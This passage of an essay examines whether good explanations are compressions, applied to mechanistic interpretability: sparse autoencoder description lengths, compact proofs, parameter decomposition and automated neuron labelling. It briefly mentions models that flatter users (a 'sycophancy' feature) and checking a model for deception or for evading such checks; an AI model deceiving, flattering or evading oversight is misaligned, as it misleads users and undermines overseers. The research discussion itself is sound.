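Whether this saves the thesis depends on when we choose the rule for which errors count. If we may choose it after hearing the explanation, the thesis becomes empty. For the sentence "the mayor owns a dog", we could count only errors about whether the mayor owns a dog. The sentence would then be a perfect code for what matters, and one bit would be enough to send it. Any sentence is a good compression under some rule, so the claim that every good explanation is one doesn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The same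 problem arises when someone designs a code after seeing the data.

If the question comes first, the thesis has content, because it predicts that the better of two correct answers leaves a hearer with fewer bits to learn, given what she already knows. We could test this by asking people to compare answers. But this thesis is much narrower than the original, since the person who asks the question decides what an explanation has to recover, and compression only ranks the correct answers.

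The number of bits saved does not always rank answers correctly, either. Suppose a blood test is positive for everyone with untreated syphilis and for nobody else. "Because his test was positive" saves the same 6.6 bits as the real answer but, like the flagpole's shadow, explains nothing. To exclude it, we need van Fraassen's requirement of relevance, which here means that the answer has to give a cause. The reply therefore preserves the saving claim but gives up the sufficiency claim, because length and accuracy no longer determine how good an explanation is.

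### What a system believes and wants

Putting the question into the distortion measure also makes the measure depend on our goals, which matters when the thing we explain may have goals of its own. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to measures of meaning that depend on a goal assigned from outside, including measures based on distortion, because the information is then meaningful to the scientist rather than to the system. This isn't a problem when we explain rust, which has no point of view. But people who study an AI system often want to know what the system itself represents and what it is trying to do.

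This question is clearer if we separate two things that researchers call features: a component inside a model and what that component represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosophers' terms "vehicle" for the first and "content" for the second. For example, entry 22860 in the dictionary for Llama-3-8B is a vehicle, and noun gender is its content if the label is correct.

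Chalmers argues that even a correct list of contents is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". He therefore calls for propositional interpretability, which would describe a system by its attitudes to whole propositions, such as beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence. The kind of attitude matters because a system that believes some group is often denied loans is very different from one whose goal is to deny them loans. His long-term aim is "thought logging", an ongoing record of a system's most relevant attitudes. An entry for a chess program might list the goal of winning and a confidence of 0.8 that a certain move will achieve it.

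Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly provide lists of concepts rather than propositions. Chalmers thinks that some entries may correspond to propositions, but that no list could include every proposition. Even the simpler entries can be hard to classify. One entry found in an Anthropic model, labeled "sycophancy", is active when the model flatters its user. Chalmers points out that the entry may represent a trait of the model rather than a concept it is using, since a person can be sycophantic without having the concept.

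The compressionist can treat part of this as missing information. Suppose ten people live in ten countries, one in each, and a list of active concepts includes all twenty names. There are 3,628,800 ways to pair the people with the countries, so a reader who wants to know who lives where needs nearly 22 more bits. Those bits may be available in the model's activations. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained one classifier to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to match the names to the countries. Including the pairings makes the message longer but doesn't require a different kind of representation.

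Attitudes are harder to treat in this way. One extra bit could mark a proposition as a belief or a goal, but we would still need a reason to choose between them. Chalmers looks for that reason in what normally causes a state and how the system uses it. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the board game Othello and found that a classifier could read the position of every piece from its activations. When they altered the activations so that a black piece on one square read as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network was using the activations as a model of the board, because they both matched the board and affected the network's moves.

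Meng and colleagues (2022) found the layer of a language model that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and edited it so that the model would write "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But later work, which Chalmers cites, found that such edits can fail in the other direction, so that the model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The sentence "the model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is short and correctly predicts the travel advice, but it also predicts this second completion, which the model did not give.

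A compressionist would count that answer as a correction, and the sentence might still save bits overall. Chalmers accepts that a description of the algorithm will often predict a system's behaviour better than a description of its beliefs and goals. He defends descriptions of beliefs and goals because people can follow them, because they capture generalisations that the algorithm obscures, and because they give the system's reasons. The first two advantages fit with compression into a short description that a person can use. The third depends on whether the system really has the belief or goal, which has to be established by experiment, however many bits the description saves.

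## Short mathematical descriptions of a network

Researchers can't test what a network believes without some account of its parts, and they have mostly tried to make that account short. Many hope that a short mathematical description will also be short when put into words, which is the transfer claim. In a 2024 research agenda, Lee Sharkey, first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defined progress as finding descriptions that are shorter for the same accuracy, or more accurate for the same length. A network needs a semantic description as well as a mathematical one, so researchers have four quantities to improve at once, the length and accuracy of each description.

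| | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical description | How many parts the method divides the network into | How closely those parts reproduce the network's behaviour |
| Semantic description | How many words or concepts it takes to say what the parts do | How well those words predict the network's behaviour |

A description of a network can be accurate but long. Neurons are the network's own units, so a description in terms of them can be exact, but a neuron that responds to several unrelated kinds of text needs a very long label. Some researchers have instead divided networks into polytopes, the regions within which a network acts as a single linear function. Polytopes capture more of the network's structure, but there are exponentially more of them than neurons.

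Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do better on the mathematical side, but Sharkey acknowledged that nobody had a formal reason to expect sparse parts to have short labels. The approach seemed to work, and researchers vaguely assumed that the data consist of features that occur rarely.

### Sparse autoencoders as codes

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, looked for a better target than sparsity. Suppose we want to send a friend a network's activations and can accept some error. We send the SAE's dictionary once. Then, for each activation, we send only the numbers of the active entries and their strengths. This is a lossy two-part code. If $L_0$ entries are active out of $D$, and each strength takes $B$ bits, an activation takes at most about

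$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. Having fewer active entries shortens the message, but a larger dictionary lengthens it, because each entry number takes more bits. Someone who counts only active entries ignores this second cost and can always improve the score by widening the dictionary, until every activation has its own entry.

Their main example is an SAE for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI whose activations contain 768 numbers. About 65 of the SAE's 25,000 entries are active at a time, so at 7 bits per strength an activation takes 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. The other extreme is a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Only one entry is then active, but identifying it takes 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the total as 13,993 bits, which is 1,999 multiplied by 7, but their formula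 adds the two numbers, which gives about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest code of the three, but by a much smaller margin.

These figures leave out the dictionary, which contains about 19 million numbers, or 307 million bits at 16 bits per number. The SAE saves nearly 4,000 bits per activation compared with the full list, so the total savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 77,000 tokens, which is very little text for a language model. The size of the dictionary is therefore not a serious objection if there is plenty of data.

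A more serious problem is that the SAE recovers only 93% of the variance, while the full list is exact apart from rounding. By Shannon's formula for Gaussian numbers, a code without features needs at most about 1,470 bits to recover 93% of the variance in 768 numbers. The SAE's 1,405 bits can be cut by about 300, because the order of the active entries doesn't matter. But most of the saving still comes from accepting an error, and much less from the features. A short code is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right parts.

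Minimising description length does prevent some of the splitting that sparsity encourages. As dictionaries grow, broad features tend to break up into narrow ones, such as dozens of entries for the letter P in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse a simple case with two properties. Suppose that 10% of inputs are in French and 10% are about cooking. A dictionary could have one entry for each property, or it could have three entries: "French and about cooking", "French but not about cooking" and "about cooking but not French". With three entries, no more than one is ever active, so this dictionary is always sparser. Whether it is also shorter depends on how often the two properties occur together:

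| Inputs with both properties | Two entries | Three entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the properties are unrelated) | 0.94 bits per input | 0.95 bits per input |
| 8% (they usually occur together) | 0.94 bits per input | 0.69 bits per input |

Minimising description length keeps the two simple entries if the properties are unrelated, but leads to three entries if they usually occur together. In the second case, two short labels become three longer ones, so the transfer claim fails even though the mathematics counts bits rather than active entries. It would fail less badly if the language had a short word for the combination, as English has "queen" for "female and royal".

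In another of their cases, half of all inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. An ordinary SAE tends to learn the entries "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which take 1.62 bits per input. A code that first specifies whether there is an animal and, if so, whether it is a bird takes 1.5 bits. Its labels are also shorter in this case, just "animal" and "bird". Sparsity favours the first pair because at most one of its entries is active at a time.

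In addition to short length, Ayonrinde and colleagues require "independent additivity", which means that a person can understand each feature separately and then add the explanations together. In their example, "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" combine into "the big blue bouncy ball". Without this property, a reader would have to consider combinations of features, and 25,000 features form over 300 million pairs. A zip file lacks the property because the meaning of each bit depends on the bits around it. English sometimes lacks it too, since a toy elephant is not an elephant. This requirement concerns what readers can manage, and the need to add it counts against the sufficiency claim.

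They tested the approach on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of different sizes but the same reconstruction error, and calculated the description length for each. The entries in the narrow dictionaries looked like small fragments of digits, while those in the widest looked like whole digits from the set. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its entries looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

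Strokes are parts a person might name, which is encouraging for the transfer claim, but Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the entries by eye and did not label them. They define an explanation as typically a statement in natural language, then omit that step in a footnote and treat the entries themselves as the explanation. It also isn't obvious that strokes have shorter labels, since "a narrow seven" is no longer than "a diagonal stroke on the right". The advantage of strokes is that they can be reused, so a few dozen labels can cover thousands of images.

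### What there is to describe

Several readers of Sharkey's agenda doubted that an SAE shortens anything. One pointed out that it adds parts to the network and makes its predictions worse, and that if worse predictions are acceptable, training a smaller network would shorten the description too. Sharkey answered that researchers want to describe what a network does on a dataset, rather than the network alone. For each input, such a description lists the parts that are active. If the parts are reusable, a new input may need only a new combination of parts already described, whereas giving every input its own part would lengthen the description each time. On this view, a smaller network with equally good predictions is no easier to explain, because it packs the same computations into fewer parameters.

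They also disagreed about how large this object is. Developers often train a language model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so one reader thought the network and dataset together were only about 20 times larger than the network. Sharkey multiplied the two sizes, because every parameter can act on every token. By his count, a network with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens would have 20 billion billion interactions to describe.

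Both figures can be right, because they count different things. Anyone who has the network and the dataset can reproduce the full record of interactions by running the network on the dataset, so the record's Kolmogorov complexity is hardly greater than that of the network and dataset together. A reader needs a longer description only if they cannot run the network. Sharkey's measure therefore needs some limit on how much computation the reader does, just as the explanation of why three stars move chaotically was valuable only to someone who could not simulate them.

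The critics also asked what counts as a "part". If any computer program is allowed, some short program probably describes the network's behaviour better than an SAE does, though perhaps nobody could read it. If only certain kinds of parts are allowed, the result depends on which kinds are chosen. Sharkey had no formal definition. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers still have no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description, and the field relies more on human judgement than on mathematical principles.

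Another critic doubted that a complete explanation could be much smaller than the network. For a 10-terabyte model, this would mean a manual as long as 10 million copies of *Moby-Dick*. The critic allowed that human concepts might shorten it by a factor of 100, to 100,000 copies. That factor is a guess at the size of the claimed saving.

Sharkey found the estimate reasonable, but expected AI systems to do most of the reading and thought few uses would require the whole manual. For instance, checking a model for deception might require explaining only 0.0001% of the network. That share of a 10-terabyte manual would be about as long as ten novels, which a person could read. Preventing a model from learning to evade such checks might require explaining nearly all of the network.

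A critic in a related discussion rejected the whole goal, arguing that someone who wants to understand a car wants an account of how a combustion engine works, not a list of every plate and cable. That account is short because it answers one question and leaves out nearly everything else about the car. The reader's question determines what to leave out, as it did for the mayor with paresis.

### The length of a proof

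One participant in these discussions suggested treating a proof about the network's behaviour as the explanation and measuring the proof's length. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on very small networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 networks to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest, and the networks were correct about 99.9% of the time. Each proof shows that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

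Someone who knows nothing about how the network works can prove its accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. To find shorter proofs, the researchers worked out the mechanism. The network gives each number over three times as much weight as the next smaller one, wherever it appears in the list, and then copies the numbers with the most weight. Knowing which parts of the network matter, the researchers needed to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Using the rest of the mechanism shortened the proof again but weakened its guarantee, because they had to assume the worst about anything they did not check.

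| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole account of the mechanism | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. Proof length has an advantage over program length because it counts work. The instruction "Run it on everything" is very short, but it leads to a very long proof. Proof length is also sensitive to whether the account is correct. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that fitted the simplified account more closely. Because such proofs assess accuracy and simplicity together, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them as a test of explanations found by other methods.

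These results give the transfer claim some support, because much of the saving came from facts that we can state in a few words, such as that the order of the numbers does not matter. But the guarantee also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. One algebraic trick for handling sums, which works only because some parts of the network hardly vary, raised the guarantee from 35% to 70% with about the same number of operations.

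Some short explanations also cannot become short proofs. The networks contain many small irregularities that do little harm in practice. A reader may be satisfied to hear that these don't add up, which is true and brief but proves nothing. Unless the researchers can show why they don't, the proof has to assume that the irregularities combine in the worst possible way, and it may then guarantee almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason a person could understand. They also acknowledge that the proofs did not teach them anything substantially new about the networks.

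### Dividing up the parameters

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), at Goodfire and elsewhere, tried to shorten the description of a language model's parameters. They rewrote 24 of the tables of weights in a small model with 67 million parameters as sums of simple pieces. Each piece reads one direction in the incoming activations and writes one direction in the outgoing ones. The pieces and a small remainder must add up to the original weights. Training reduces how many pieces the model needs for each input and how often it needs each one, while keeping its output nearly the same when the other pieces are missing. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text.

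Removing all the unneeded pieces at once and checking the output is not enough to show that a description reflects how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary lookup table. For every input, we invent a piece that produces the correct output by itself, and we declare it the only one needed. Each input now has a perfectly accurate description that is one piece long. But the pieces have nothing to do with how the network computes its outputs, and we didn't have to look inside the network to invent them.

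Bushnaq and colleagues exclude such tables by requiring the output to stay the same whichever of the unneeded pieces are present, even if an adversary chooses the most harmful combination. The lookup table fails because pieces invented for other inputs would interfere. The requirement also lets researchers combine descriptions of single inputs into a description of the whole model. Minimum description length would penalise the table for its size without testing whether the pieces belong to the network.

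The method also seems to avoid splitting. When the researchers made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. With methods more like SAEs, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

The short description is not very accurate yet. With only the needed pieces present, the model predicted text about as well as the original model did after 8% to 12% of its training. An adversary did moderate damage when it searched for 20 steps and changed the output drastically when it searched for 160. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete resistance to adversaries is desirable, because an adversary can exploit random interference that hardly ever matters in practice. They have not settled how much resistance is enough.

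Many of the pieces have simple labels, such as one that is active on the word "it". But if each label takes five words, labelling the 205 pieces the model uses to process a single token takes more than 1,000 words. Explaining one behaviour can take fewer pieces. For a prompt in which the model should close an angle bracket, 14 pieces were enough to pass a lenient test, but the resulting account failed completely against an adversary. With a stricter test, a similar prediction two tokens earlier in the prompt required 162 pieces. A person could follow a one- or two-paragraph description of 14 pieces, but it would leave out much of what the model does.

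The researchers also found that some of their pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations. Adding two pieces together can produce one that is just as simple by the mathematical measure, but its label needs an "or". This helped motivate the penalty on how often the model needs each piece, which favors splitting such pieces. So when the method produces pieces with short labels, it is partly because people looked at what the pieces responded to and changed the mathematics accordingly.

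Bushnaq and colleagues leave open which description should be short. SAEs shorten the description of a network's activations, while their own method shortens the description of the parameters in use. They ultimately want a short description of the computation, the steps that lead from an input to an output. They call their measure a proxy for this and know of no principled way to measure how simple a computation is. In an earlier post, *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey argued that splitting and absorption suggest sparsity is the wrong target, and presented minimum description length as an attractive alternative. One reader asked why it was attractive.

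### When shorter mathematics means shorter words

The most detailed formal answer comes from Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They describe a network as a diagram of connected components, and divide the cost of explaining it into two amounts:

$$L = L^{\text{rep}} + L^{\text{int}}$$

The representation cost, $L^{\text{rep}}$, is the number of bits needed to describe the components and their connections. The interpretation cost, $L^{\text{int}}$, is the number of bits needed to match the components' functions to terms a person understands. For the gender entry in Llama-3-8B, the representation cost covers the list of 4,096 numbers, and the interpretation cost covers the step from that list to "noun gender". The sum of the two costs is an upper limit on the length of the shortest version of the explanation.

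Now suppose that somebody redraws the diagram so that the representation cost falls but the network still computes the same function. If $M$ is the old version and $M'$ the new one, the total cost does not rise as long as

$$L^{\text{rep}}(M) - L^{\text{rep}}(M') \ge L^{\text{int}}(M') - L^{\text{int}}(M)$$

Gauderis and colleagues call this the parsimony criterion. The mathematics must save at least as many bits as the interpretation adds. The criterion follows from simple arithmetic, which does not show that it is ever met. To guarantee that it is, they assume that the code used for the mathematics gives one diagram a shorter code than another only if the first is at least as easy to interpret. Every shortening of the mathematics then meets the criterion.

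This is the strongest formal support for the transfer claim, but the added assumption is nearly the same as the claim. Gauderis and colleagues motivate the assumption with a conjecture from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. They say their theorems do not depend on the conjecture being true. They prove that transfer would work with a suitable code, but researchers still have to find one. The number of active entries in an SAE is not suitable, because moving "begins with e" into the elephant entry reduces that number but makes a label longer.

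No single code would probably suit all human readers. The criterion assumes that the same person interprets both versions in the same way, but the effort needed to interpret a description depends on what the reader already knows, as it does for "noun gender". A code may therefore rank diagrams correctly for one reader and wrongly for another.

The criterion also adds together bits that matter to a reader and bits that don't. Suppose a new diagram saves 10,000 bits in describing the components but adds 1,000 bits of interpretation. It easily meets the criterion, but the reader never looks at the numbers inside the components, and she has about 70 more words to read, at Shannon's figure for English. We could give the interpretation more weight, but somebody would have to choose the weight. The total is also only an upper limit, so it can fall while the explanation itself gets longer.

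Gauderis and colleagues accept that mathematical simplicity does not guarantee understanding, and that a measure which assumes unlimited computing power is a poor model of people. They argue that compression still often produces interpretable parts in practice. The pen strokes and the bird example support this, but the French cooking example and the pieces that served two computations count against it. The transfer claim therefore seems to hold for some measures and some features, and researchers have to examine the labels to find out which.

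### Many explanations for one network

Even an ideal measure of length might not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two inner layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every subnetwork, and they found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. For each of these, they found an average of about 536 ways to read the neurons as logical operations, such as "and" and "or", that were consistent with the neurons' activations. This made more than 45,000 interpretations in all.

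In words, one explanation might be that the network checks whether at least one input is 1 and then rules out the case where both are. Another might be that it checks separately for the first input without the second and the second without the first, and accepts either. Both describe the function correctly and are about equally short, but they attribute different intermediate steps to the network. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could be carrying them out. They tested these strictly, by changing the intermediate values and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 places that passed, and both algorithms passed.

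The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. The median number found by starting from subnetworks rose from 38 with two neurons in each inner layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but not to one. Méloux and colleagues conclude that simplicity cannot select a single explanation, and question whether anyone should reject an entirely different explanation just because it involves one more neuron.

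Any of these explanations can be used to predict the network's outputs, and some of them may be true at the same time, since a network can compute "or" in one place and "and" in another. Finding out which steps produce the output requires more evidence. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also justify leaving out the parts it doesn't mention. The adversarial test for lookup tables is one way to check this, and it would probably rule out many of the 85 subnetworks.

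These networks are far smaller than any language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over. However, they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working subnetworks in its last few layers alone. If language models are similar, two researchers could give the same part different labels, equally short, and both cite behaviour that fits.

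## Verbal labels for the parts of a network

Researchers can choose between rival labels for the same part of a network by testing what each label predicts. A single dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have language models write and test the labels. The usual test measures how well a label predicts when a feature is active, and we can use the result to calculate how many bits the label saves.

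### How models write and score labels

The method comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 excerpts of text through the smaller model and gave GPT-4 the 20 on which a neuron was most active. GPT-4 wrote a short phrase describing what these had in common. GPT-4 then acted as a simulator, using only the phrase to predict the neuron's activity on each token of other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

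Most labels scored badly. According to OpenAI's summary, more than 1,000 of the 307,200 labelled neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports an average score of 0.160 for a sample of 400 neurons. The score is a correlation, so its square is the share of the variance that the predictions explain after the best rescaling. That share is 64% for a score of 0.8 and less than 3% for a score of 0.16.

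One reason is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bills and colleagues also tried adjusting a direction in the activations until its label scored well. In one layer, the adjusted directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The researchers chose these directions to suit the labels, whereas anyone who relies on the transfer claim chooses the mathematical part first and expects it to have a good label.

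Researchers now mostly label the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), using a stricter procedure than before. Labels written from only the strongest examples tend to be too specific, as *Beyond Top Activations* found when human raters judged labels for image networks. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore gives the labelling model up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the feature's range. Two language models write labels and test each other's labels on separate articles. The tests include deliberately hard examples, in which a similar feature is active but the labelled one is not.

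Detection and fuzzing are easier tests than simulation. In detection, a model reads a label and an excerpt and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the excerpt. In fuzzing, the model reads an excerpt with some words marked and decides whether those words match the label.

A high score on such a test may have little to do with the label. Chen studied stored fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public library of features, where excerpts had an average of 3.6 marked words when the feature was inactive and 1.9 when it was active. A rule that only compared the number of marks with the number expected for an inactive feature was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of excerpt, while the language models that read the labels were right 83.8% of the time. Chen did not find that the models relied on counting marks, and removing the difference in counts hardly changed the score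 of the one model Chen retested. But a label saves bits only if it improves on what the receiver could already have guessed, so its score means little until we know how well someone could do without the label.

Labels help when the test contains no such clues. On ordinary text, one commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activity when it was given the right label, and 0.013 when it was given a label for a different feature. The open model Llama-3.1-8B reached only 0.194 with the right labels, so the number of bits a label saves depends on the model using it.

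### What a label costs and saves

Suppose that a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and we want to record only where it is active. Without a label, the best we can do is build a code around the 1% rate. Each active token then takes $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, and each inactive one takes 0.0145:

$$100 \times 6.64 + 9{,}900 \times 0.0145 \approx 808 \text{ bits}$$

Now suppose a label has 80% precision, meaning that 80% of the tokens it marks as active are active, and 80% recall, meaning that it marks 80% of the active tokens. It marks 100 tokens, of which 80 are active, and misses 20 active tokens among the other 9,900. The receiver applies the label to the text, and we send the corrections, which take about 72 bits for the marked tokens and 208 for the rest, or 280 in total.

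The label saves 528 bits over 10,000 tokens, or about 0.053 per token. If the label is roughly 40 characters long, it takes about 100 bits to encode, at the 2.4 bits per character implied by Shannon's 1948 estimate of redundancy. The savings exceed those 100 bits after about 1,900 tokens, which is only a few pages of text, so almost any label this accurate will save more bits than it uses.

The calculation ignores how strongly the feature is active and treats the tokens as independent. It also assumes that the receiver has the text, knows the label's two error rates, and understands English well enough to apply the label as the sender expects. Sending the error rates would add only about ten bits. Knowledge of English is a much larger assumption, but the receiver uses the same knowledge for every label in the dictionary.

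The table gives the result for some other labels, before adding the cost of the label itself.

| Precision | Recall | Bits left to send |
|---|---|---|
| No label | No label | 808 |
| 80% | 80% | 280 |
| 8% | 90% | 559 |
| 64% | 50% | 527 |
| 50% | 100% | 200 |

The label with 8% precision would score very well on a detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples, because it classifies 90% of each correctly. But inactive tokens are 99 times as common as active ones in ordinary text, so the label gives 990 false alarms for every 90 active tokens it correctly identifies. It saves less than half as many bits as the label with 80% precision and recall.

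### What the bits leave out

The precision of 64% and recall of 50% come from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that GPT-4 had scored at 0.8 or more. To measure precision, they had a model write sentences containing what each label describes, so precision on natural text may differ. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday. Among these labels, those that GPT-4 scored higher were not more accurate. If the same error rates held for our feature, a 100-bit label would save as many bits as it uses after about 3,600 tokens.

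Huang and colleagues also show how a partly false label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score used ten excerpts, five with the strongest activity and five chosen at random, and these would rarely include "2001". Counting bits over a large body of text reveals the mistake. If the two years are equally common, the label has 50% precision and 100% recall and leaves 200 bits to send, while "the year 2000" leaves none. But 200 is fewer than the 280 left by the label with 80% precision, so a label can be a good code even when half of its predictions of activity are wrong.

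Vague labels are harder to assess. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the words "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. A label used as a code needs a definite decoding rule. The simulator supplies one when it interprets the phrase, but a person may interpret it differently. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing explanations.

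The label may also describe the text more than the network. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers can find a plausible label for an arbitrarily chosen direction in a network's activations. Chen cites two studies in which SAEs with random directions, or SAEs for networks with random parameters, scored nearly as well as ordinary ones. This can happen because even an untrained network passes on information about which word it has received. A label for such a feature can save bits without describing anything the network has learned.

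A label that saves bits on one kind of text may not save any on another. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored labels for features of a small language model on four collections of text, and the average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. Some of this variation is reasonable, since a feature for web pages should not be active on computer code. But the highest-scoring features also changed between two general collections of web text, and even between random samples from one collection. Rewording the labels changed the scores much less, which suggests that the scores depend on what a label means and not just on its wording.

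The most serious omission is that a record of when a feature is active does not show what the feature does, and better sampling would not fix this. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. The neuron might cause the network to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The label "full stops" saves the same number of bits in both cases.

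Bills and colleagues had a second score that seems to address this. They replaced the neuron's real activity with the simulator's predictions and measured how much the model's output changed, compared with using the neuron's average activity. A score of 1 means the output stayed the same, and 0 means the predictions were no better than the average. They mostly used the correlation instead because it takes much less computation. But the second score wouldn't show what the full-stop neuron does either, because the label only has to predict the neuron's activity, which the network itself then turns into capital letters or a count.

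### Tests by intervention

To find out what a neuron does, we have to change its activity and see what follows. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", then replaced some neurons' activity with their activity on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year, the model should output 2001. The researchers ran similar tests for labels about numbers, verbs, times and places.

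Changing neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels generally affected the answers about as much as changing neurons chosen at random. The effect was somewhat larger for labels about numbers. It was much larger for neurons whose activity closely matched the relevant words in the test sentences, so the network did have neurons that mattered for these tasks, but choosing by label had missed them. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, so part of the problem may be the choice to label individual neurons.

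Other researchers write labels from a feature's effects. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used the words a feature makes more likely. To test a label, they forced the labelled feature to a high value while the model wrote some text, then did the same with two other features. A judge had to pick the text that matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of features in Google's Gemma 2, the judge picked the right text 49.2% of the time with labels based on inputs and 56.5% with the best labels based on outputs. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence were generally best at predicting both a feature's inputs and its effects.

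In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes one phrase for what activates a feature, one for the words the feature makes more likely, and one for how the two are connected. For example, one feature is active in sentences about business competition and makes words about war more likely. Neither half of that description is enough alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Among 215 features with good phrases for both input and output, the two meanings differed in 70.7% of cases. Most of these pairs had an understandable link, as in a feature that responds to "tourism" and promotes the names of places such as Malibu. But about 7% of the features had no clear link, including one that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

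A record of activations and outputs, however long, doesn't in general determine a feature's effects. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove this for a broad class of functions a network might compute. Ordinary inputs change the activations only in certain directions, but an intervention can change them in another. Two functions can therefore give the same output for every recorded activation and still respond to the intervention in opposite ways.

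They also compared predictions with what happened when they switched off single features, in four pairings of a language model and an SAE. Predictions from observed activations got the direction of the change right in only 17% to 35% of cases. The method can do worse than a coin toss because it predicts no change for some features. Predictions from the network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes inside it, were right 91% to 97% of the time. Someone with access to the whole network can therefore calculate most of these effects, which isn't possible from a record of activations alone.

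### Adding interventions to the record

As with the flagpole, a compressionist can respond by including interventions in the data that a label has to predict. In the test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, reporting which of the three texts came from the labelled feature takes $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. If the judge's mistakes fall equally on the other two texts, labels based on inputs save about 0.08 bits per test, and labels based on outputs about 0.16. If each label is 100 bits long, the savings would equal its length after about 1,300 tests for an input-based label and about 620 for an output-based one.

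So a better description of a feature's effects now gives a shorter message. The two possible full-stop neurons would also get different labels, because "makes the next word start with a capital" would save bits for one but need constant correction for the other. This answers the objection that compression cannot distinguish what a feature causes from what it merely accompanies.

The total now depends on how many interventions the record contains. With 10,000 tokens of text and 100 tests, our label with 80% precision and recall saves 528 bits, while even a perfect account of the feature's effects saves at most 158. The compressionist can reply that we should send both phrases, since each saves more bits than it takes to send, and this fits the finding that combined labels do best. But a perfect 100-bit phrase about effects doesn't shorten the total until the record has 64 tests, even though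 the feature has the same effects after one test and the phrase is just as true.

We could avoid this by counting every possible intervention, but then we would have to decide which ones matter and how much. A label may be right about a small intervention and wrong about a large one, because the gradient can change as the activations move. Someone who wants to stop a model from producing certain text cares most about a feature's effects at the strengths she plans to use, while someone who wants to detect a certain kind of input may not care about the effects at all. Adding interventions therefore supports the saving claim, since it penalizes false causal labels more, but it doesn't establish the sufficiency claim.

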